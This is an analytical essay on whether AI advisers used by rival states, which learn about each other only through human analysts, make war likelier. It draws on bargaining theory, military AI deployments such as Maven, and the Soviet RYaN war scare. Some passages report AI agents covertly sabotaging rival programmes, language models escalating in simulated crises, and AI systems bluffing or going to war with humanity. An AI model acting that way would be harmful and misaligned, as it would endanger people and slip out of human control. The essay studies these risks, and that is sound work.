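# The risk of war between rival AI systems that know each other only through humans

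## The scenario, the argument behind it and the terms it uses

Governments and companies increasingly use AI systems to judge what a rival is doing and how to respond. The rival often has such a system too, but the two systems have no official channel between them. Each system's information about the other comes mostly from people such as intelligence analysts, diplomats, operators and negotiators. This isolation may make war more likely. No known war has started this way, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from bargaining theory, the history of crises and experiments in which language models (AI systems trained on text to read and write language) play opposing leaders.

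Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute a strait. A patrol drone belonging to A hits a survey ship belonging to B, and two sailors die. Each government has an AI system that reads its intelligence reports, estimates what the other side will do next and ranks the possible responses. B's system recommends moving aircraft from the coast to inland airfields because A might bomb them on the coast, and B's generals agree. A's analysts see the aircraft move and report it as a likely preparation for attack. A's system has only that report, so it raises its estimate of the chance of an attack and recommends putting missile crews on alert. B's analysts report the alert, and B's system treats it as confirmation that the aircraft were in danger. A's system never receives the reason for the move, though B's system has it on file in plain language. Whether A should have believed that reason if it had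 arrived is a separate and important question.

A and B are principals, the states or companies that control an AI system and for which it acts. The analysts are human proxies, people who carry information between a system and its rival. The exchange of alerts is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Escalation is inadvertent when no one with authority intended it. One system "knows" something about the other only in the sense that the information is among its inputs.

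### The five premises

The argument that isolation makes war likelier has five premises.

1. Rivals rely on AI systems in decisions about conflict.
2. Those systems have no direct channel, meaning a link over which they exchange messages without a human rewriting or relaying them.
3. Each system is therefore poorly informed about the other.
4. Poor information makes fighting likelier.
5. A direct channel would lower the risk.

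The systems might have no channel between them and still be well informed, if the analysts are good or the rival's conduct is easy to read. The bargaining theory of war supports the claim that poor information leads to fighting, because uncertainty about a rival's strength or resolve can make a gamble on force look worthwhile. But someone could accept the first four premises and reject the fifth, because a channel between the systems can also carry lies and threats or rush decisions, or because a better telephone line between two presidents would be enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) comes close to the fifth premise when it calls for "AI-compatible communication protocols between nations" before autonomous weapons go into service, though it's unclear from that wording whether machines or officials would communicate.

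How much the first premise matters depends on how much the principal delegates. With the least delegation, the AI system only advises. It summarises, forecasts or simulates, and people decide what to make of the result. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* describes this kind of use in foreign ministries, where AI drafts speeches, detects early signs of conflict and can simulate negotiations, but remains a tool that diplomats control. A system can also recommend a specific action that humans usually approve, as B's did with the aircraft. With the most delegation, it acts alone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a case in which leaders who want to look tough in negotiations write stricter defence rules directly into fleets of border drones. One boundary violation then triggers an automated response that crosses a deeper boundary, with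 each response provoking another. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a shift from AI as a supportive tool towards agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text and can interact with one another under little human supervision.

A system can learn about its rival from human report, observed behaviour or direct exchange. Human report covers everything that people write or say about the other side, secret or public. For instance, 中国军网, the Chinese military's news site, has published *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"), an article on the Pentagon's main AI platform. Observed behaviour can be informative even when it consists of silence. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie,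 2024) recalls that in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov worked out that the United States was building an atomic bomb because American and British scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on fission. Direct exchange means messages between the systems themselves, or one system examining the other. The distinction between report and observation can be slight, because the same events can reach a system either way. A's system would have been learning from behaviour if it had received the raw radar tracks of B's aircraft, but it received an analyst's paragraph that already interpreted them.

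War between states means sustained fighting between their armed forces. Most of what matters here happens earlier, during what the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group, calls militarized bargaining, which means using or threatening military force to get one's way in a dispute. Companies have no armies, so their nearest equivalent to war is a fight that leaves both worse off than a deal would have, such as mutual sabotage of models and data centres, or a price war that ruins both. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* offers a definition that fits both states and companies, calling a conflict costly if there was another possible outcome that everyone involved would have preferred. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) But companies can usually go to court over a broken agreement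 and states usually can't, so findings about one don't automatically apply to the other.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument seems to have no single originator. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, has worked on the theory behind it. In January 2020 the group published a research agenda on conflict between such systems, Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The group's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* builds on that agenda and argues that AI systems could still end up in conflict even if each were very clever and shared its principal's aims. Its example is the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments in 1962 would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, but they came close to it because they nearly failed to strike a bargain. The essay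 applies this to "joint AI-human systems" as well as to machines acting alone, so it bears on AI advisers as well as autonomous weapons.

It also describes a kind of isolation that a crisis hotline would not fix. A system tends to do well against counterparts that resemble those it met in training. Rival developers who build separately may therefore end up with systems that disagree about which threats are credible and which offers are fair, and that have never had a chance to discover this. Clifton adds that systems opaque to one another might be able to redesign themselves to be more transparent, but decline to if the redesign would take long enough to put them at a strategic disadvantage. He is also unsure that partial improvements help, because an agent that gets somewhat better at making its commitments believable may issue more threats.

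Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, and two former technology executives made a more political argument in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2024. They warned of an "existential security dilemma". In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe. Their argument rests mostly on how little rivals will know about each other's progress. Developers already train the largest models on networks cut off from the internet, and states or companies may stop publishing research, or publish false research that AI has helped to fabricate. Nobody will know who is ahead, and a sudden breakthrough could change who is. They think governments will therefore assume the worst and put speed and secrecy before safety. They also describe action short of war, such as an AI agent secretly sabotaging a rival's programme, as Stuxnet did, the computer worm thought to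 have wrecked a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges.

This strongly supports the idea that rivals will know little about each other, but it concerns leaders who can't see how far the other side's AI has progressed. It is weaker evidence on whether one AI system would misread another. The Cold War comparison that makes the worry persuasive is also about contact between humans. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, attributes the absence of a nuclear exchange in the Cold War to constant direct contact between leaders and to the openness that arms control brought, which together made each side fairly certain of the other's intentions and capacities.

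The closest match to the scenario is a chapter by Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, begins with Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, though some of the "agents" turned out to be people. He then asks what would happen if national governments used such agents as strategists. The agents would be judging countries whose own policies came from other agents, and leaders would be afraid to step in because the exchange had reached machine speed. He doubts that leaders will ever hand over strategy completely, but thinks they may drift a long way towards it. He cites evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people let a model make judgments for them when problems are tiring and uncertain.

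Mazarr also gave strategy scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, had the models react to one another's moves, and then had them discuss the lessons. The exercises suggested a contest of dozens of moves a day, in which agents constantly probe for advantage and even models aware of the risk of escalation can be drawn into it. He calls this "admittedly anecdotal evidence", since it rests on a small number of queries and scenarios with a few specific models, and it is a weak basis for a forecast. It gives the argument about isolation some support, because it suggests that AI strategists could escalate without anyone wanting them to. But the danger Mazarr describes comes from systems that interact constantly and very fast, which weakens the case for connecting them.

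### Do rivals already rely on AI in decisions about conflict?

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the software outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, and its AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which weapon to assign to each target. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own budget line. In his memo, he called for AI-supported decision-making to become a cornerstone of US strategy, as the Croatian outlet tportal reported in *Pentagon prelomio*, relaying Reuters.

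Use of Maven has grown quickly. A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware gave a figure of just over 20,000 active users in March, so the counts probably differ in what they include. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The growth followed the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war, an average of about one every four minutes.

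Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets. This puts Maven in the middle degree of delegation, where the system recommends targets and people approve them. It is less clear how much scrutiny that approval involves. The director of the agency then in charge of Maven said that it can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and one Army corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a team of 20 had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per target.

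Other states are also adopting AI for military use. NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025. The Belfer study group lists Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems, Ukraine's use of Palantir software to locate Russian troops around Kherson, and the use of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by researchers at Xi'an Technological University to generate military simulations. Iran used AI in 2026 to track tankers and US helicopters, according to Singer's *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

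Nearly all of this concerns how to fight. The scenario requires AI to influence whether to fight, how far to escalate and when to stop, and there is little public evidence of that. Maven lets users "weigh response options", and the Pentagon is extending it to modelling, simulation and the positioning of forces, as ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes. The Joint Staff, which serves the most senior US officers, uses Maven. The software is therefore close to the people who make the larger decisions, but this doesn't show that it has changed any decision. Singer, a writer on military technology, sees no connection between the decision to go to war with Iran and the AI scenarios that researchers fear.

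Singer argues more broadly that no government will hand a nuclear launch decision to a machine. He was responding partly to a King's College London study in which language models in simulated crises nearly always resorted to nuclear weapons. A launch system would have to withstand false data from an enemy, which developers have found very hard to achieve, and there is no data on how to fight a nuclear war that could be used to train it. There are also legal barriers. A US statute calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. But Singer puts most weight on politics, arguing that leaders, especially autocrats, don't give away the most important decision of their lives. In China, one man holds the authority to launch. Militaries also have little use for AI in nuclear decisions, because nuclear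 targets are large and mostly chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

This argument is persuasive about nuclear launch, but what applies to Washington and Beijing may not apply to every nuclear power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the Soviet Union built the "dead hand", a system for automating nuclear retaliation, and that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

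Singer is less convincing when he extends the point from launch to advice. He writes that leaders would not blindly follow an AI system's advice against their own judgment. That is probably true, but advice can also shape their judgment. In the dispute over the strait, starting from an estimate that is too high would be enough to mislead A's leaders, even if they did not defer to the system. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise argues that AI's main nuclear effect is in how it helps humans think about escalation and bargaining.

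Singer accepts that AI raises the risk of war even when leaders delegate no decisions to it, partly because it can shorten the time they have to decide. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and weigh a response. Manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which rely on AI-enabled guidance, cut that to under 10 minutes. People under such pressure tend to fix on the first ideas proposed, and some of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the first days, before anyone had time to argue them down. Although the AI in this example only guides the missile, a leader with six minutes to decide has little choice but to rely on whatever summary is on the screen.

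Researchers disagree about how this pressure would lead to war. A RAND researcher quoted by the World Economic Forum (2018) feared that AI would make people think they will lose if they hesitate, and so give them "itchier trigger fingers" while humans remained nominally in control. According to a review by Alnajar, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, writing in the same volume as Mazarr, concludes from experiments and wargames that fear is much less likely to lead to a first strike than anger or overconfidence. If she is right, an adviser that makes its principal too sure of winning is more worrying than one that makes its principal afraid. Singer expects such overconfidence while the technology is new. He argues that no government will reveal what its military AI can really do, so the first direct encounter between two such systems will probably come in a live confrontation, before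 either side has had a chance to learn how the other's system behaves.

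## Why two sides fight when both would be better off settling

The fourth premise, that poor information makes fighting more likely, depends on why wars happen. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the account that later theorists have built on. He argued that because war harms both sides, both would be better off agreeing beforehand to roughly the outcome that fighting would have produced. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred, not just that one side expected to gain from fighting.

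In his example, two players can share $100 if they agree on a split. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average ($50 minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose A wins a war with probability p, and the war costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> to war. This interval, called the bargaining range, is as wide as the two costs combined, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the two can divide the prize.

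Fearon found three ways rational governments could still end up fighting. One side may have private information, such as its real strength, and a reason to misstate it. A deal may fail because one side could gain by breaking it later, which is called a commitment problem. Or the stakes may be impossible to divide.

### When one side doesn't know how strong the other is

Suppose the strait that A and B dispute is worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. B is either strong, in which case it wins 60% of wars, or weak, in which case it wins 30%. B knows which it is, but A knows only that B has a 40% chance of being strong. A makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. A strong B expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, a weak B expects 30 − 10 = 20, and each rejects any offer below what it expects.

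| A offers B | If B is weak (60%) | If B is strong (40%) | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | B accepts, A keeps 80 | B fights, A expects 30 | 60 |
| 50 | B accepts, A keeps 50 | B accepts, A keeps 50 | 50 |

A does better by offering 20, so war follows 40% of the time. A knows the risk and takes it because the low offer usually works, so war can start without either side making a mistake. If A knew whether B was weak or strong, it would offer 20 to a weak B and 50 to a strong one, there would be no war, and A would average 68. A's ignorance therefore lowers its average by 8, which is 40% of the 20 that a war wastes. B gets the same either way, because A makes the only offer and never gives more than it thinks it must. In this version of the game, only A has a reason to seek better information.

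Ignorance doesn't always lead to war, though. The low offer pays only while A puts the chance of a strong B below 60%. Above that, A offers 50, both kinds of B accept, and there is peace even though A still doesn't know whom it is dealing with. An AI system that overrated B's strength could therefore keep the peace at A's expense, while one that underrated it would make war likelier. (In the crisis over the aircraft, A's system overrated B's readiness to attack, which is a different and more dangerous mistake.)

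B can't solve the problem by telling A which kind it is, because a weak B gains 30 by passing as strong (it gets 50 instead of 20). If A believed claims of strength, every B would make them, so A learns nothing from them and goes back to offering 20. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if it doesn't bind the sender or itself change either side's payoff. Fearon proved that, in a game much like this one, letting B send such a message changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided A doesn't choose its demand at random. He concluded that lack of information can't by itself explain a war, and that the explanation must include whatever stops the sides from sharing information.

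A direct channel between the two systems may not solve this problem. B's system could send A's system a faster and more detailed account of B's forces, but if it serves B, it has the same 30 to gain from exaggerating. A can still have reason to believe B's claims if the two sides deal with each other often enough for a reputation to matter, or if B backs the claims with an action that a bluffer would lose too much by taking.

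In July 1914 the German government discounted an accurate warning from Russia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile the German chancellor hid how firmly he backed Austria, because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. This may be why Britain gave no stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for anyone to back down.

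Governments also understate their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved. If it could have convinced the Russians of its strength, they might have made the concessions it wanted. But they had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Military AI seems likely to create the same problem, because proof of what a system can do may also help a rival defeat it.

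### When neither side can promise to keep the deal

Commitment problems can lead to war even when neither side has any secrets. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied this in a laboratory game in *Preventive Wars*. A rising player and a declining player divide 10 tokens, then another 10. Each time, the rising player proposes a split, and the declining player accepts it or fights for all 20. A fight costs each player 5 tokens. The declining player wins 80% of fights in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

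Fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 to the declining player. The rising player can hand over at most 10 in the first stage. It can also promise some of the second 10, but by then the declining player's threat to fight is worth only 1, so the rising player has no reason to keep that promise. The declining player can foresee this, so it attacks. On average the rising player gets −1, though it could have had 9 if it had been able to commit to its promise.

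In Fearon's version, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for being left alone, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger, so it wasn't worth proposing. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to gamble on the information they had, but he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

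Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Let d be the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy, and Δ the increase in the rising side's chance of winning. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side fights when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift in power has to exceed 25 percentage points to cause a war. No shift is large enough if war would destroy half the prize or more. A slow shift is also less likely to cause a war, because it gives the rising side time to appease its rival with a series of concessions.

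Powell found the same mechanism in two other kinds of commitment problem. One arises when there is an advantage to striking first. A state that keeps talking then gives its rival the chance to strike, which shifts power to the rival. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting would do each side damage worth 10, Fearon's formula leaves no stable split when striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such a stark case, and thinks first-strike advantages matter mostly because they narrow the range of possible deals. The other kind arises when the disputed thing is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the Winter War followed.

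Fearon's last explanation is that some stakes can't be divided, such as the Spanish throne. A dispute over it set off the Franco-Prussian War. He thought this the weakest of his three explanations, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done for construction contracts. Powell argued that indivisible stakes aren't a separate cause of war. A and B could always draw lots for the strait, with the same odds that a war would give them. A weak B would then have its 30% chance without losing 10 by fighting. But the loser of the draw could refuse to accept the result and fight anyway, which is a commitment problem.

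### When fear alone leads to attack

A security dilemma can end in war even when both states prefer peace. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are ten times those in Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* for a related choice, between limited and total war.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A attacks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

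Both sides do best if both hold back. But suppose A thinks B will attack with probability q. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − q) to A, and attacking is worth 3(1 − q) + q, so attacking is better for A when q is above one half. B faces the same calculation, so each may attack solely because it expects the other to, even if neither wants anything the other has.

The threshold depends on how bad it is to be caught unprepared. If that outcome is worth −4 instead of 0, A attacks once q passes one sixth. Moving its aircraft inland left B less exposed, so B had less reason to strike first. But the move helped peace less than this suggests, because A's system received news of the move without the reason for it and raised its estimate of q.

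Fearon thinks communication would easily solve a game like this, and calls it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem. He is probably right about two governments that already believe each other to be peaceful. Without that belief, a reassuring message is hard to trust, because a state that has decided to attack would send one too. It gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 1 if its rival attacks. And if a surprise attack were worth more than 4, attacking would be the better choice whatever the other side did, so no message could reassure either side. Fearon compares that case to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

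The game does not show how often fear works this way in practice. Jacquelyn Schneider concludes that fear is less likely than anger or overconfidence to lead to a first strike, which is a reason not to give the game too much weight.

### What better communication can fix

Better communication helps most with honest uncertainty, when both sides gain from understanding each other and neither gains from deceiving. This is true of the uncertainty over why B moved the aircraft, if B was only protecting them. Communication helps much less when one side gains from being misread, as B does if it is weak. It doesn't help when both sides already expect a shift in power, or when one side will have every reason to break a promise.

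More information can even bring war closer, as Powell argues it did in the 1930s. Britain and France were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made larger and larger concessions to find out. They learned that no concession they could accept would satisfy him. A few days before the war, Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east. On this reading, Britain fought because its uncertainty had mostly gone. Powell also points out that civil wars often last for years after both sides have learned what the other can do, which is hard to explain by a lack of information.

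Experiments give some support to this ranking of causes. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) varied private information and the commitment problem separately in the laboratory. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. This counts somewhat against premise 4, because rivals in an AI race would expect power to shift.

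The results from Abbink and colleagues fit the theory less well. In theory, their basic game should always end in war, but the declining player attacked in the first stage only 56.6% of the time. When the rising player could bind itself to its second offer, theory predicts no war, but the attack rate fell only to 44.3%, partly because the rising player often offered too little. The rate was lower still, at 28.9%, when the players could not make binding offers but could send each other free-form messages for two minutes before each round.

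The kind of talk mattered. In every version without binding offers, the rising player announced a plan for the second stage, and this had no effect. The players who chatted seem to have used the time to agree on an equal division, either 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. This is some of the better evidence that a channel could help even where in theory it should make no difference. But the players were students in Nanjing who earned about $10 each, and two AI systems might not share a sense of what is fair.

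### Applying the model to advanced AI

Goldstein uses the bargaining model to ask whether AI systems with broadly human abilities would go to war with humanity. He argues that both of Fearon's main mechanisms would be unusually strong. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI system's chance of winning a war from its benchmark scores, AI systems can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike their training, and there would be no earlier wars between humans and AI systems to learn from. This uncertainty would also make bluffs more likely to work.

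He adds that humans and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same data. In Fearon's model, strictly rational sides can't do this, because the same information should lead them to the same estimate. But Fearon suspected that real governments often do, perhaps more often than they disagree because of secrets. He knew of no clear case in which a government facing a stubborn rival had concluded that its own chances of winning must be lower than it thought. Two rival AI systems built by different developers could also exchange all their data and still disagree about who would win.

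Some of Goldstein's argument does not carry over to two states that use AI advisers. For example, he worries that AI systems would lack the familiar stopping points that have kept some human wars limited, because they would have no cities or civilians, but the two states still have both.

Goldstein's argument about growth does carry over to rival AI systems. AI systems have improved fairly predictably as developers used more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI. Each of these could change a side's chance of winning a war. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because rational states may be able to handle gradual change by bargaining. The two sides could also come into dispute over AI development itself. Any compromise that lets one side improve its systems a little also gives that side a little more power,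 so the agreement shifts the balance of power it was supposed to settle. Goldstein is writing about humans and AI systems, but a treaty between two states on how far each may develop its models would have the same problem.

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies the model to states racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. One problem he sees is private information. Satellites can show how large a rival's data centres are but not which algorithms run there, though spies inside the rival's leading project would help. He worries more about commitment. He thinks a state that reached superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no other country could meaningfully constrain it. Nobody could then punish it for breaking a treaty, so its rivals could not rely on its earlier promises and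 might have good reason to attack while they still could. They would have much less reason to attack if it could somehow guarantee to share the benefits.

Powell's condition gives a rough check on Delaney's argument. A jump from even odds to certain victory, a shift of 50 percentage points, justifies a preventive war only if the war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake. A full nuclear war would surely destroy more. Abbink and colleagues found something similar on a small scale: when they raised the cost of fighting from 5 tokens to 9, the declining player attacked only 26.8% of the time, and hardly at all in the later rounds. Delaney's argument therefore seems stronger for sabotage or a limited strike on data centres, or for a state that expects its nuclear deterrent to stop working.

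A reader who had looked into that last possibility put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, because reliably disabling another country's nuclear forces is so hard. Another reader expected the technology to look like a harmless commercial product for some time, so that rivals would see it more like the spread of military computing than like a new missile. They might then not notice the shift in time to fight over it. Greater openness could make them notice sooner. Delaney thinks shared knowledge of what each side's AI can do probably lowers the risk of war, but he accepts that a government could also learn something that frightens it into acting.

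Powell describes another cause of war that could arise in an AI race. A state may attack because keeping up its defences for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

### When the sides aren't single, rational actors

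These explanations treat each side as a single actor that weighs gains and losses sensibly. Fearon knew this left a lot out. For example, leaders often enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, and he thought such causes of war were very important in practice.

Powell shows how a divided state can go to war when a united one would settle. Suppose state A has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. If A were united, it should accept any share above 48% of the prize, and its rival would be willing to give up to 68%. But the faction that governs A has only a 50% chance of staying in power if there is peace, and a 90% chance after a victory, and whoever is in power takes nine tenths of what the state has. By Powell's formula, the faction will then accept no less than about 79%, which is more than the rival will give, so no deal is possible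 even if both sides have perfect information. An AI adviser that served this government faithfully might well recommend war, and a channel to the rival's system would give it no reason to change that advice.

AI systems may not be unified either. When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* online, one reader objected to its assumption that a single human party would face a single AI party. Goldstein replied that his argument requires only one AI system, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Another reader doubted that anyone could negotiate with a dangerous AI, any more than with a hurricane. That objection is weaker when the conflict is between two governments with AI advisers, since people on both sides can make a deal. But a government may well use several models, from different developers and in different ministries, and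 these could give conflicting assessments of the rival or conflicting advice about what to offer it.

Goldstein defends the assumption of rationality as a hard test, since war can happen even if both sides play as well as possible. That doesn't mean the model can predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the dispute over the strait, A makes the same offer of 20 every time, and whether war follows depends on which B it faces. Even if a channel between the two systems lowered that 40% risk, one crisis ending peacefully would be very weak evidence that it had worked.

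## What is lost and gained when humans carry the information

B's system had a record that the aircraft were moved because A might bomb them on the coast. That explanation would have to pass through at least four people to reach A's system via official contacts. An operator reads the output of B's system and summarizes it for an official, who decides what to tell A. An official on A's side hears the message and writes it up, and an operator enters the write-up into A's system.

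Any of the four people who carry the message can damage it, and most of this damage requires no bad faith. B's operator might shorten three pages on exposed airfields to "precautionary relocation". B's official might wait two days for permission to speak, or leave out the reason for the move because it would show A where B is vulnerable. He might add a threat so that B doesn't look frightened. A's official might misunderstand a translated phrase, or might write "B claims the move is defensive", which is accurate but adds a doubt that wasn't in the original. A's operator might then file that sentence with B's propaganda.

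### How errors build up along a chain

The bargaining game over the strait, in which A's best offer led to war 40% of the time, gives an idea of how much such errors matter. Suppose A now receives a report on whether B is strong or weak, and the report is right 80% of the time in either case. The report must come from someone who wants to inform A, such as A's own spy, because A can learn nothing from B's own claims in this game.

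In 100 such disputes, B is strong in 40 and is correctly reported as strong in 32 of them. B is weak in the other 60 and is wrongly reported as strong in 12. A report of "strong" is therefore true in 32 out of 44 cases, or 73%. That is above the 60% at which A starts to prefer the generous offer of 50, so A offers 50 and there is peace. After a report of "weak", the chance that B is strong is 8 in 56, so A offers 20. War follows only in the 8 cases where a strong B was reported as weak.

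Now suppose the spy tells an analyst, who tells A, and the analyst also gets the message right 80% of the time. The report A hears is true if both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or if both are wrong and their errors cancel out (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), for a total of 68%. A report of "strong" is now true in 27.2 cases out of 46.4, or 59%. This is slightly too low to change A's offer, so A offers 20 whatever it hears.

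| What A receives | Chance that B is strong after a report of "strong" | A's offer after that report | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | (40% without a report) | 20 | 40% |
| One person's report, 80% accurate | 73% | 50 | 8% |
| The same report relayed by a second person, 68% accurate | 59% | 20 | 40% |

If r is the accuracy of the final report, A starts to act on it when

0.4r / (0.4r + 0.6(1 − r)) > 0.6,

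which means when r is above about 69%. The risk of war doesn't rise smoothly as accuracy falls. It is 12% when the report is 70% accurate and 40% when it is 68% accurate. Longer chains need better people. If n people each pass the message on correctly with probability p, the final report is right with probability (1 + (2p − 1)<sup>n</sup>)/2. With four people, each has to be right more than 89% of the time for A to take any notice.

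This supports premise 3, but it is a weaker argument for a direct channel than it looks. A ignores the report that is right 68% of the time because it averages slightly more by doing so, 60 instead of 59.7. If A followed the report anyway, the risk of war would be 12.8%. Also, the second person, the analyst, does harm only by retelling the report. If the analyst forwarded the spy's original words, the report would still be right 80% of the time, so a rule that people pass on documents instead of summaries could do as much good here as a link between machines.

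The calculation also assumes that mistakes are unrelated and as likely to reassure as to alarm. In the best-documented real case, most of the mistakes were in the same direction.

### RYaN, a computer model fed by officers in the field

In the late 1970s and 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, tried to use computers to tell whether the West was about to launch a nuclear attack. The programme was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the government declassified in 2015.

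According to the Board, the programme centred on a model that scored Soviet power against American power. It set American power at 100. Military and economic specialists built the model from about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on what had decided the Second World War. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and in serious danger below 40, at which point the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the Politburo, the committee that ruled the country, received monthly reports. The Board suspected that such a number appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers. But it couldn't tell how much the model influenced them, and it found no evidence that they had tied any plans to the score.

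The KGB also asked its officers abroad to look for signs that a Western government had decided to attack. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) lists some of the signs the KGB considered: unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, blood drives, museums moving their collections to safety and the mass slaughter of livestock. From February 1983, KGB offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new.

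None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed that an attack was imminent, but they sent alarming material because Moscow wanted it. In March 1984 the head of the office had a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England, sent to Moscow as a top-priority cable. The cable was marked "of strategic importance" and gave no specific source. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. The office also reported a local appeal for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. The Board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' worry led to more reports, which worried them further.

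The officers left their doubts out of their reports, though those doubts were probably the most useful information they had. The reports exaggerated NATO's readiness to attack, the same mistake A's system made about B.

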